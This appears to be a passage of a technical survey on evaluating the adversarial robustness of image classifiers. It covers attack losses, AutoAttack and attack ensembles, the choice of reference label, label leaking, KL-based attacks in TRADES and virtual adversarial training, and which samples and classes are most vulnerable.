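| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 73.98 | 72.03 | 71.94 | 71.76 | 71.15 | 71.25 | 71.10 | 71.10 |
| Mixed classifier, CIFAR-10 | 74.96 | 69.55 | 69.52 | 69.49 | 68.98 | 68.96 | 68.43 | 68.06 |
| Residual network, CIFAR-100 | 48.19 | 43.93 | 43.90 | 43.66 | 43.00 | 43.03 | 42.83 | 42.68 |
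| Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.47 | 59.80 | 59.31 | 57.97 | 57.50 | 57.58 | 57.35 | 57.26 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 58.42 | 59.17 | 58.63 | 57.24 | 56.63 | 56.69 | 56.53 | 56.42 |

With plain PGD, the probability margin found more errors than cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss on all 29 models. Its lead over the best of these three was at most 1.56 points and was widest on ImageNet. Among the older losses, DLR was stronger than cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR models but weaker on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models. The ImageNet models have different designs and were attacked with a smaller budget, so the comparison doesn't show that the images caused the reversal.

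Two other methods beat the probability margin under plain PGD on 28 of the 29 models: MIFPE, which rescales the logits at each step, and the method from *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, which switches between losses during a single run. In that paper's own tests, alternating beat the single losses on all 25 models. The paper attributes this to switching, which makes the search visit more distant points.

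Xie and colleagues' full attack, PMA, also changes its loss partway through. It spends the first 25 steps either raising p_r or lowering p_y, and the remaining 75 raising the difference p_r − p_y. Lowering p_y gives the same gradient signs as raising cross-entropy, so a run that starts this way is a cross-entropy attack followed by a probability-margin attack. The two-stage procedure comes from an earlier attack based on the margin loss. Replacing that loss with the probability margin while keeping the procedure lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.55 points. Replacing plain PGD with the two-stage procedure while keeping the probability margin lowered it by 0.52 to 1.06 points. On these models, the search procedure generally mattered more than the choice between these two losses.

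This success is surprising because the probability margin is an untargeted relative of f2, which failed on more than half of Carlini and Wagner's cases. The models' confidence likely explains the difference. Schwinn and colleagues found an average confidence of about 0.67 on most of the defended models they studied, and at that level the probabilities still respond to changes in the logits. Carlini and Wagner attacked an undefended MNIST network, where the probabilities start very close to 0 and 1 and so respond much less.

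Xie and colleagues also attacked five of the ImageNet models on a million captioned pictures from the web. Because these pictures have no ImageNet labels, the researchers measured the share of predictions that each attack failed to change. This share was 3.56 to 11.86 percentage points higher for PGD with cross-entropy than for PMA. On ImageNet test images, the difference in robust accuracy between the two attacks was 1.9 to 8.9 points for the same five models. The two measures are not identical, but the results suggest that a weak attack can be more misleading on some data than on others.

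### One run per rival class

A targeted margin loss replaces the largest rival logit with the logit of a fixed class t, so its gradient with respect to the logits stays at +1 for t and −1 for the true class throughout the run. BETA and the earlier MultiTargeted attack by Gowal and colleagues both use this loss for each rival class in turn.

MultiTargeted picks a new target class at each restart. To keep the total computation comparable with an ordinary attack, it gives each target fewer restarts. On datasets with many classes, it can be limited to the incorrect classes with the highest logits. It reduced the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group to 44.03%, the lowest on that model's public leaderboard at the time. It reduced the robust accuracy of the group's MNIST model to 88.36%, but Gowal and colleagues reached 88.21% with a tuned version of ordinary PGD. Their guarantee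 for linear classifiers does not hold for non-linear ones in general, and they could construct examples where ordinary PGD does better.

Croce and Hein's targeted DLR needs a different denominator:

Targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

With the original denominator, if the target class had the third-largest logit, the loss would be exactly −1 whenever the prediction was correct, so its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits avoids this but requires at least four classes.

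Nine targeted runs of the DLR attack found more errors than five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.48 points. On MNIST, the targeted version found fewer errors on six of nine models. Nine runs of 100 steps take 80% more computation than five, so some of the targeted version's advantage comes from the extra computation.

### Why AutoAttack combines losses and searches

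Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, untargeted, in a single run of 100 steps.
- **Auto-PGD with targeted DLR**, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, also with nine targets and 100 steps each. It approximates the boundary between the true class and the target by a flat surface.
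- **Square Attack**, the gradient-free random search, with up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. CIFAR-10 has nine incorrect classes for each image, and the targeted runs target all of them. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they target only the nine incorrect classes with the highest scores on the original image.

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five models. The last is the model with a discontinuous output that Square Attack had exposed.

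| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Mądry's group, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Discontinuous output, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

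Each attack falls well short of the best one on at least one model. FAB left the discontinuous model's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unchanged images. Targeted DLR was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while cross-entropy's largest shortfall was 89 points. Attacks with similar success rates can also succeed on different images, which is why the combined attacks reduce the accuracy of Wang and Zhang's model to more than 2 points below what the best single attack achieves.

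For 48 of 49 deterministic defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the defence's original paper had reported, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Cross-entropy was worth including in AutoAttack partly because it was the strongest attack overall on defences that add randomness to the classifier.

### Minimum-norm ensembles

Scionis and colleagues object to AutoAttack's fixed design as well as its single ε. Users can't tell how much more a different set of attacks would find, and they can't trade accuracy for computing time. The researchers instead combine attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

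The method first runs a large pool of attacks on each model and keeps the smallest successful perturbation for each image. This gives the lowest curve of robust accuracy against ε that the pool can produce, called the attack frontier. A greedy algorithm then builds an ensemble that uses fewer queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. At each step, it adds queries where they most reduce the gap to the frontier per extra query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, and each larger ensemble extends the smaller one. For the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the algorithm allocated queries to both the cross-entropy and DLR versions of Auto-PGD, which supports mixing losses. For ℓ∞, it used only 100 of the 12,000 queries on targeted runs.

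The ensembles were tested on 13 defences that were not used to build them. Over the whole curve, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 for ℓ1, on 12 for ℓ2 and on 10 for ℓ∞. This comparison favours the ensembles, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as they do and leaves out AutoAttack.

Robust accuracy at the benchmark's usual ε doesn't have this problem. For ℓ2, the largest ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models, and its average robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower. For ℓ∞, it was at least as strong on only 5, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average, or two of the 1,000 test images, while using at most 6,691 queries per image. The case for replacing AutoAttack is therefore good for ℓ2 and weak for ℓ∞ at the usual ε. The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, so, as Scionis and colleagues accept, it can't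 faithfully test defences that obscure their gradients.

The adjustable query budget lets a tester reject some defences early, because more queries can only lower a robustness curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older defence's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new one without running more queries.

### A wrong definition of success

A varied set of attacks doesn't help if they all use the wrong definition of an error. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, study defences that give each of the K classes a "dummy" partner. The defender trains a network with 2K logits to place attacked images in the dummy partner of their true class, and counts a prediction of "dummy cat" as "cat".

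An attack causes an error only if some other class overtakes both the true class and its dummy. With y + K as the index of the dummy, the correct margin loss is

(largest logit outside y and y + K) − max(z_y, z_(y+K))

The ordinary margin loss treats the dummy class as a wrong class. Suppose an attacker can reach two outputs for a picture of a cat. The first has logits of 1.5 for cat, 2.5 for dummy cat and 1 for dog. The second has 2 for cat, 2.1 for dummy cat and 2.3 for dog. All other logits are lower in both outputs. The ordinary margin loss is 1.0 for the first output and 0.3 for the second, so the attacker picks the first, which the defender classifies correctly as "cat". The correct margin loss, which counts dummy cat as cat, is −1.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the attacker would pick the second, which the defender misclassifies as "dog".

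DAWA increases a weighted sum of the cross-entropies for the true class and its dummy class, after rescaling the logits as MIFPE does. The weight on the true class is 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_(y+K)))), so whichever of the two has the higher logit gets most of the weight. A moderate c worked better than a very large one, which makes the weight switch abruptly between 0 and 1.

On one CIFAR-10 model with dummy classes, robust accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack, 32.01% under 100 steps of DAWA and 29.52% under a longer version with 1,000 steps. On the other five models tested, robust accuracy under the longer version was also at least 10 points lower than under AutoAttack. The margin loss, usually one of the better choices, gave the weakest attack on the first model, with robust accuracy of 73.03%, compared with 62.71% for PGD with cross-entropy. This makes sense because the margin loss raises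 only the score of the highest-scoring other class, which here is often the dummy, while cross-entropy also raises the scores of the real classes.

An evaluator could merge each class with its dummy by taking the larger of the two logits, then attack the K merged logits. The ordinary margin loss would then match the defender's rule. Tuning the usual attacks or adding more of the same kind would not fix the mismatch.

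### One loss or several

Strong evidence supports using a single well-designed attack on today's leading models. PMA came within 0.37 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models that Xie and colleagues tested, and in a timed run on one ImageNet model it took 3% as long. PMA is therefore good enough for comparing versions of a model during development, or for testing on a million images, which they estimated would take AutoAttack several months.

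But these are leaderboard models, chosen after AutoAttack had already exposed the defences that had misleading gradients. A new defence has not been screened in this way, and the probability margin would fail on a model with very large logits for the same reason that cross-entropy does. Such a failure can overstate robust accuracy by tens of points. An ensemble protects against it, but uses more computation than necessary on models where one attack would have been enough.

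A smaller ensemble may be enough for models already known to have usable gradients. PMA combined with targeted Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time. However, this combination omits Square Attack, the only attack in AutoAttack that does not depend on gradients.

Small gains in attack strength can change how models rank. When Xie and colleagues ran 17 attacks together on the ten CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy was less than 0.2 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure for nine of them. For the mixed classifier it was 0.99 points lower, falling from 68.06% to 67.07%, which moved that model from third place to fifth.

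## Which label the attacker uses

Most of the attacks described so far raise the loss for the true label. An attacker who doesn't have that label, for example with unlabelled pictures from the web, has to move away from something else, and this can change which perturbation is best even for the same input and loss function. Cross-entropy accepts any list q of K class probabilities as its reference:

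CE(q, p) = −(q_1 log p_1 + … + q_K log p_K)

Here p is the model's output on the perturbed input, and q stays fixed during the attack. The gradient with respect to the input is Jᵀ(p − q), so a different q gives a different search direction. Attackers commonly use one of three references:

- **The true label:** q is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere.
- **The predicted label:** q is 1 for the class that the model predicts on the clean input.
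- **The full output:** q is the model's own list of probabilities on the clean input.

Attacks that use the true label differ from attacks that use the predicted label only on clean inputs that the model misclassifies, because the two labels are the same on all other inputs.

### A misclassified picture

Suppose the cat picture has logits of 1.8 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog, so the model wrongly predicts dog. For simplicity, assume the attacker can change each logit independently by up to 0.3. The table shows the exact maximiser for each reference.

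| Reference | Logits at the maximum | Prediction | Cross-entropy for the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (1.8, 2, 0) | dog, wrong | 0.87 |
| True label (cat) | (1.5, 2.3, 0.3) | dog, wrong | 1.26 |
| Predicted label (dog) | (2.1, 1.7, 0.3) | cat, right | 0.61 |
| Full output | (2.1, 1.7, −0.3) | cat, right | 0.57 |

An attacker who uses the true label lowers the cat logit, and the picture stays misclassified. If the attacker uses the predicted label instead, the attack lowers the dog logit and corrects the model's mistake, even as it raises the loss for "dog" from 0.67 to 1.01. The full-output attacker also ends up at "cat", but the best push towards "dog" scores less than 0.001 lower, because this objective increases with any change in the output, whether or not the change makes the prediction worse.

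### Robustness with respect to predictions

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, report robust accuracy alongside a second measure, "robustness w.r.t. predictions". It is the share of inputs on which an attack against the clean prediction fails to change that prediction. Unlike robust accuracy, it doesn't require the prediction to be right. If the attacks are exact,

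robustness with respect to predictions = robust accuracy + share of inputs that are wrong but stable

The second measure is therefore never below robust accuracy, and exceeds it by at most the error rate on clean inputs. For example, with ten equally common classes, a classifier that labels every input "cat" scores 100% on the second measure but has a robust accuracy of 10%.

Ding and colleagues use the pair to tell whether low robust accuracy comes from ordinary mistakes or from vulnerability to attack. They adversarially trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on a version with pixel values pushed towards 0 or 1. The first had a clean accuracy of 85.4%, a robust accuracy of 43.2% and a robustness with respect to predictions of 43.6%. The last two differ by only 0.4 points, so the attack could also change the network's predictions on nearly all of the 14.6% of images it misclassified.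 For the second network, the three figures were 79.9%, 79.4% and 98.4%. It made more mistakes on clean images, but the attack could change only 1.6% of its predictions.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) similarly split robust error into natural error, the error on clean inputs, and boundary error, the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary. By this split, the first network's robust error of 56.8% consists of 14.6% natural error and 42.2% boundary error. The second network has 20.1% natural error and only 0.5% boundary error.

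Using the predicted labels for the attack but the true labels for scoring can give a misleading robust accuracy. In the example above, the attack would turn an error into a correct answer and raise the measured accuracy. Counting every clean error as an error under attack fixes this, and attacks on the predicted and true labels then give the same robust accuracy for the same search.

### Label leaking

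Attacks that use the true label can also fail. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on a mixture of clean images and FGSM images made with the true labels. The network then correctly classified 76.6% of clean validation images, but 88.7% of FGSM images at a budget of 8 levels out of 255. The attack therefore corrected the network's prediction on at least 12.1% of the images, which the attacker would have done better to leave unchanged.

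They call this label leaking. They think a one-step attack that uses the true label changes the image in such a simple and predictable way that the network learns to recognise the change and infer the label from it. For a two-class linear classifier, for example, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is −ε y sign(w). Each label therefore has a single pattern, whatever the image shows, and anyone who can detect the pattern knows the label. The linear classifier can't exploit this, because the pattern lowers its margin, but a deep network trained on perturbed images might.

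Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the model classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it doesn't. Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. A network trained and tested on single steps towards the least likely class had 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% under attack. Leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an older adversarially trained MNIST classifier, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed them because the attack caused many more errors than that.

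For evaluation, they recommend replacing the true label with the predicted label or the full output. But the predicted label did badly in training. A network trained on FGSM images made with predicted labels had 40.9% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at 8 levels, barely above the 37.9% of a network with no adversarial training. A network trained on steps towards the least likely class reached 76.2%.

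### What else could raise accuracy under attack

A small CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues trained on FGSM images was also more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. At its best checkpoint, its accuracy was 81.96% on clean images, 94.26% under FGSM and 42.64% under ten steps of PGD. By the end of training, its accuracy was 75.43% on clean images, 94.22% under FGSM and 1.49% under PGD. Label leaking would explain the higher accuracy under FGSM, but these figures alone can't establish that it occurred.

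Gradient masking is the main rival explanation. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out that a network can minimise its loss on one-step attacks either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface so curved near the data that a single gradient no longer leads to high loss. They studied an ImageNet network trained on steps towards the least likely class, which use no true label. One such step reached 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found on this network, compared with 19% on an ordinary one. The gradient was larger than on the ordinary network, so the surface wasn't simply flat. Perturbations made on a different, undefended network gave this network an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for perturbations made on the network itself.

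Masking that only makes the perturbation useless would leave accuracy near its clean level, so the perturbation must help the classifier for accuracy to exceed that level. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports accuracy above the clean level even when the attack didn't use true labels, and suggests that the one-step direction lowers the loss over a certain range of budgets. Teymourian and colleagues found something similar on overfitted networks, where "adversarial" images had a lower loss than the clean ones. If the attack uses the predicted label, a third possibility is that it corrects misclassified images, as it did with the cat.

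Leaking and masking can also occur together. If a network recognises the FGSM pattern and classifies the image correctly, its loss must bend downwards in that direction, which is a form of masking. It is unclear whether the network relies on label information to do this. To help find out, one could repeat the FGSM test on Robey and colleagues' network with the predicted label, and count the images it classifies correctly only when the attack uses the true label.

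Making the perturbation less predictable seems to help against both label leaking and gradient masking. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2019) reports experiments in which a one-step attack with a random start, aimed at the most confusing wrong class, prevented both.

### Why the divergence has no gradient at the clean input

Attackers who use the full output usually write the objective as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. With p(x) as the output on the clean input,

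KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) = sum over classes k of p_k(x) log( p_k(x) / p_k(x + δ) )

This equals the full-output cross-entropy minus the entropy of p(x), which doesn't depend on δ, so the same perturbation maximises both.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two lists are equal. It is therefore at its minimum at δ = 0, and a smooth function has zero gradient at such a minimum. The gradient formula gives the same answer. With q = p(x), the gradient is

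Jᵀ(p(x + δ) − p(x))

and at δ = 0 the bracket is zero. Unlike the vanishing gradients caused by large logits, this happens on every input and at any numerical precision. FGSM has no direction to follow, and PGD started from the clean input never moves. The full-output attack that Kurakin and colleagues recommend has the same problem, so it needs a different starting point or a different kind of step.

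### Random starts in TRADES

TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, minimises the average of

CE(x, y) + β × max over permitted δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The first term uses the true label and rewards accuracy. The second uses only the model's outputs and rewards stability, and β sets the balance between them. In the two-class theory behind the method, the second term depends on the product of the scores at the clean and perturbed inputs, and its gradient at the clean input is generally nonzero. That gradient is zero in the version that Zhang and colleagues extend to more classes, which compares the full outputs at the two inputs.

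They solve this by starting the attack slightly away from the clean input, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, they then take ten PGD steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031. Such small noise is enough because the steps use only the signs of the gradient. With β = 6, their network was 84.92% accurate on clean images and 56.61% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. Teymourian and colleagues still used ten steps and β = 6 in 2026.

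*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared the divergence with cross-entropy for the true label as the objective for the attack inside TRADES. Cross-entropy gave higher robust accuracy when training data were limited, but the divergence did better with more data.

### Second-order steps in virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, use curvature instead. Their method treats the model's output as a "virtual" label, so it also works on unlabelled data. Near the clean input, both the divergence and its gradient are zero, which leaves

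KL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Differentiating the gradient formula once more gives H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J at δ = 0, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best δ for this approximation has length ε and points along the dominant eigenvector of H, the direction in which the divergence curves most.

Computing H in full would be too expensive, so Miyato and colleagues approximate the eigenvector:

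1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at a tiny distance along d, 10⁻⁶ in their experiments. This is approximately 10⁻⁶ × Hd.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat if necessary, then set δ = εd.

This is the power iteration method, and it converges to the dominant eigenvector unless the first d is perpendicular to it. One round was enough in their tests. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, training with one round gave a test error of 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for random directions. These errors are on clean images, so they show that the direction helps training, but not how close it comes to producing the largest divergence. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) still uses one round. The argument goes back to *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial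 Training* (2015).

A second-order step can't distinguish δ from −δ, because δᵀHδ has the same value for both. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) shows this for a two-class logistic model, where the divergences in the two opposite directions differ only at third order. Suppose the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 and the attacker can move the score by 1. The second-order estimate of the divergence is 0.045 in both directions, but the true divergence is 0.059 towards the decision boundary and 0.035 away from it. The direction of the step depends on the random start, so half of the time the "adversarial" perturbation makes the model more confident in its prediction. PGD from a random start can also end up on the side away from the boundary in this model, because the divergence rises in both directions from the clean input. Trying both signs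 of the perturbation and keeping the one with the higher divergence solves the problem in this model.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Suppose a picture of a cat has the recorded label "dog". If the model predicts "cat", the evaluation counts an error before the attack begins. Raising the loss for "dog" then pushes the model further from a label that was already wrong, and may never test whether a small change would stop the model from predicting "cat". If the model predicts "dog", the attack can succeed by changing the prediction to "cat", so the evaluation counts a correction as an error.

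A wrong label can only change the outcome for its own input. If 1% of test labels are wrong, the measured robust accuracy is at most one percentage point away from what the same perturbed images would give with correct labels. An error of that size matters little when an attack cuts accuracy by tens of points, but it could exceed the 0.61-point gap between the two leading RobustBench models mentioned earlier. Much of the error should cancel in that comparison, though, because both models are tested on the same wrong labels.

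An attack that uses the predicted label or the full output doesn't use the recorded label, but a model trained on wrong labels may have learned to repeat them. Miyato and colleagues justify their virtual labels by arguing that the model's output should be close to the true distribution when there are many labelled examples, which assumes that those labels are mostly right. TRADES still trains the model on the recorded label through the first term of its loss, which dominates early in training according to *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021).

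Adversarial training may nevertheless help with poor annotations. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), cites experiments by Javanmardi and colleagues on images of blood vessels in the eye, in which adversarial training reduced the harm from inaccurate outlines. Those experiments concern the trained model's accuracy, so they don't show what a high loss means on an image with the wrong label.

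One label may not be enough for an ambiguous input. Suppose 60% of people read a badly written digit as a 7 and 40% as a 1, and the attacker uses these shares as a soft label q. If the model's output matches q exactly, the cross-entropy is 0.67 and its gradient is zero, for the same reason as with the divergence. Moving the output to 0.3 for 7 and 0.7 for 1 changes the prediction and raises the loss to 0.87. But moving it to 0.9 for 7 and 0.1 for 1 raises the loss more, to 0.98, and the prediction is still 7, the majority's choice. With a single true label and two classes, the highest cross-entropy always comes with the lowest margin, but this need not hold with soft labels.

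Label smoothing, which replaces the 1 in the true label with a value such as 0.9 and divides the rest among the other classes, can reverse the attack. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.99, its entry in p − q is +0.09, so the attack raises the loss by making the model *more* confident in the right answer. Attackers can avoid this by using the unsmoothed label, even when the defender trains on the smoothed one. Zhao and colleagues' general training procedure allows for this by using separate functions to modify the label for the attack and for the training step.

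## Which individual samples are vulnerable

Even when the labels are right, some images give way to the slightest perturbation while others withstand every attack within the budget. Which images count as vulnerable depends partly on how researchers measure vulnerability. They mainly use three measures:

- **Smallest perturbation:** the size r(x) of the smallest change that causes an error. It is zero if the model already gets the clean input wrong.
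- **Success at a fixed budget:** whether r(x) ≤ ε.
- **Rise in loss:** how far the attacker can raise the loss within ε.

The table shows four samples that these measures rank differently, assuming a two-class model in which each sample's margin falls linearly, at its own rate, as the perturbation grows.

| Sample | Margin | Probability of true class | Fall in margin per unit of perturbation | Smallest perturbation | Error within ε = 0.03 | Rise in cross-entropy at ε = 0.03 |
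|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.27 | 2 | 0 | yes | 0.04 |
| B | 3 | 0.95 | 150 | 0.020 | yes | 1.65 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.55 | 8 | 0.025 | yes | 0.12 |
| D | 2 | 0.88 | 50 | 0.040 | no | 0.35 |

Sample A is the most vulnerable when measured by the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification, but the least vulnerable when measured by the rise in loss. D is still classified correctly after the attack, even though its loss rises three times as much as that of C, which is misclassified. The fixed-budget measure can't rank A, B and C because the attack succeeds on all three.

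### Estimating the distance to an error

The smallest perturbation is hard to compute exactly for a neural network, but the first-order argument used for the loss also gives an estimate of it. Let M_k(x) = z_y − z_k be the true class's lead over a rival class k, and let g_k be the gradient of that lead with respect to the input. For a small perturbation,

M_k(x + δ) ≈ M_k(x) + g_k·δ

With a perturbation of size s, the attacker can lower the right-hand side to M_k(x) − s‖g_k‖*, where ‖g_k‖* is the dual norm. This reaches zero at s = M_k(x) / ‖g_k‖*. The attacker can choose any rival, so for a correctly classified input

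r(x) ≈ the smallest value, over rivals k, of M_k(x) / ‖g_k‖*

The nearest rival class is not always the one with the second-highest logit. If the cat picture has logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog, the gap from cat is 2 for dog and 3 for frog. If the gradient norms are 50 for dog and 100 for frog, dividing each gap by its norm gives estimated distances of 0.04 and 0.03, so frog is closer.

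Confidence can be misleading because it reflects the margin but not the gradient. The model is more confident about B than about D, but B is half as far from an error because its margin falls three times as fast. Rescaling the logits also changes the model's confidence without changing how far any sample is from an error.

### Images on which every model fails

Schwinn and colleagues, who designed the Jitter loss, checked whether defended CIFAR-10 models fail on the same images. They attacked each model separately with Auto-PGD on the DLR loss. Under attack, every model misclassified 2,423 of the 10,000 test images (24.2%), and every model classified another 3,298 correctly. Results for the other 4,279 varied by model. They describe the 24.2% as a result about 21 models, but the count covers only 19 because they left out two with negligible robustness. Including those two would have removed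 few images, if any, from the 2,423.

This is far more overlap than chance would produce. If 19 models each failed on a random half of the images, the expected number of images on which all 19 failed would be 0.02.

Attacks mostly made models confuse cats with dogs, cars with trucks, planes with ships, and deer with birds or frogs. Some of these pairs look alike, and others share a background, such as sky or water. On CIFAR-100, the errors covered only 17% of the possible combinations of true and predicted class. On ImageNet they covered 1.4%, compared with 7.2% for the most varied attack possible. Birds, cats, deer and dogs made up most of the images that every model got wrong.

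Some of those images are ambiguous or wrongly labelled. They include a seaplane that the models classify as a ship, a golf cart labelled as a car, and an old car labelled as a truck, for which a prediction of "car" is arguably correct.

Most attacks succeeded in the first iteration on the images that every model got wrong. On the images that every model got right, following the gradient hardly changed the margin loss. There may be no errors near these images, or the gradient may be a poor guide to finding them. A single gradient attack isn't enough to determine which.

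### Predicting vulnerability for an unseen model

If vulnerability largely carries over between models, it should be predictable without access to the model under attack. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, tested this on undefended networks. They measured the smallest successful FGSM perturbation for each image on three networks, then trained a small detector on each network's internal representation of the images. They then tested whether the average of the three detectors could identify vulnerable test images for a fourth network of a different design.

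The table gives results for perturbation sizes found with PGD, an attack not used to train the detectors. An image is "attackable" if its smallest adversarial perturbation is below 0.03 on all four networks, and "robust" if it is above 0.10 on all four. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged images that belong to the group) and recall (the share of the group that the detector flags), and a perfect score is 1.

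| Group | Dataset | Confidence of the fourth network | Confidence of the other three | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable | CIFAR-10 | 0.636 | 0.754 | 0.777 |
| Attackable | CIFAR-100 | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.893 |
| Robust | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| Robust | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.233 |

The detector was only slightly better than the other networks' confidence at finding attackable images. On CIFAR-100 it was much better than their confidence at finding robust images, though still not good. But with FGSM perturbations on CIFAR-10, when the task was to find every image attackable on the fourth network, the detector scored 0.683, below the 0.693 scored by that network's own confidence.

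All the methods had F1 scores of at most 0.018 on images that were attackable on the fourth network and on none of the other three. The scores are low mostly because such images are rare. If a share p of the images belongs to a group, flagging every image gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). Raina and Gales report the best score over all thresholds, including the one that flags every image, so a best score of 0.018 means that p is at most 0.9%. Almost every image that was attackable on the fourth network was also attackable on at least one of the others.

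### Differences between classes

Adversarial training leaves some classes far more vulnerable than others, even when every class has the same number of training images. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same CIFAR-10 network with and without PGD examples at 8/255. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
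|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from zero in all four classes, but the gain was smallest for cats, which also lost the most clean accuracy.

Much the same classes are strong or weak from model to model. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how far each class's accuracy lay above or below the model's average. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity of these per-class deviations between any two architectures was above 0.93, where 1 means an identical pattern. Changing the optimiser, learning-rate schedule or weight decay made even less difference. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) found that cat was the weakest class in 13 of 17 defended CIFAR-10 models. Its score uses the gap between the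 two highest probabilities instead of an attack, and such confidence measures are an unreliable guide to distance from the decision boundary.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Xu and colleagues point to differences in variance between classes. In their analysis of two bell-shaped classes with different spreads, an attacker who can move every point by ε effectively moves each class's centre ε closer to the other, which shifts the best boundary towards the more spread-out class. Suppose a compact class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a spread-out class at 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The best threshold is −0.34 for clean data and 0.24 if the attacker can move points by 1. This shift raises the clean error of the spread-out class from 12% to 19% and lowers that of the compact class from 5% to 1%.

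In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that similarity between classes matters more than variance within a class. They trained one robust classifier on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on the same cats and four non-animal classes. Cat was the hardest class in the first task and the easiest in the second. Since the cat images were the same, their variance can't explain the change. Across all ten classes, robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the others and showed no correlation with its variance. However, they measured the distances inside a trained robust model, and a model that confuses two classes is likely to place them close together.

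Similarity can't be the whole explanation either. Two classes are equally far from each other, so distance alone can't explain why one does worse. In Lee and colleagues' own two-class theorem, this difference comes from unequal variances and shrinks as the classes move apart.

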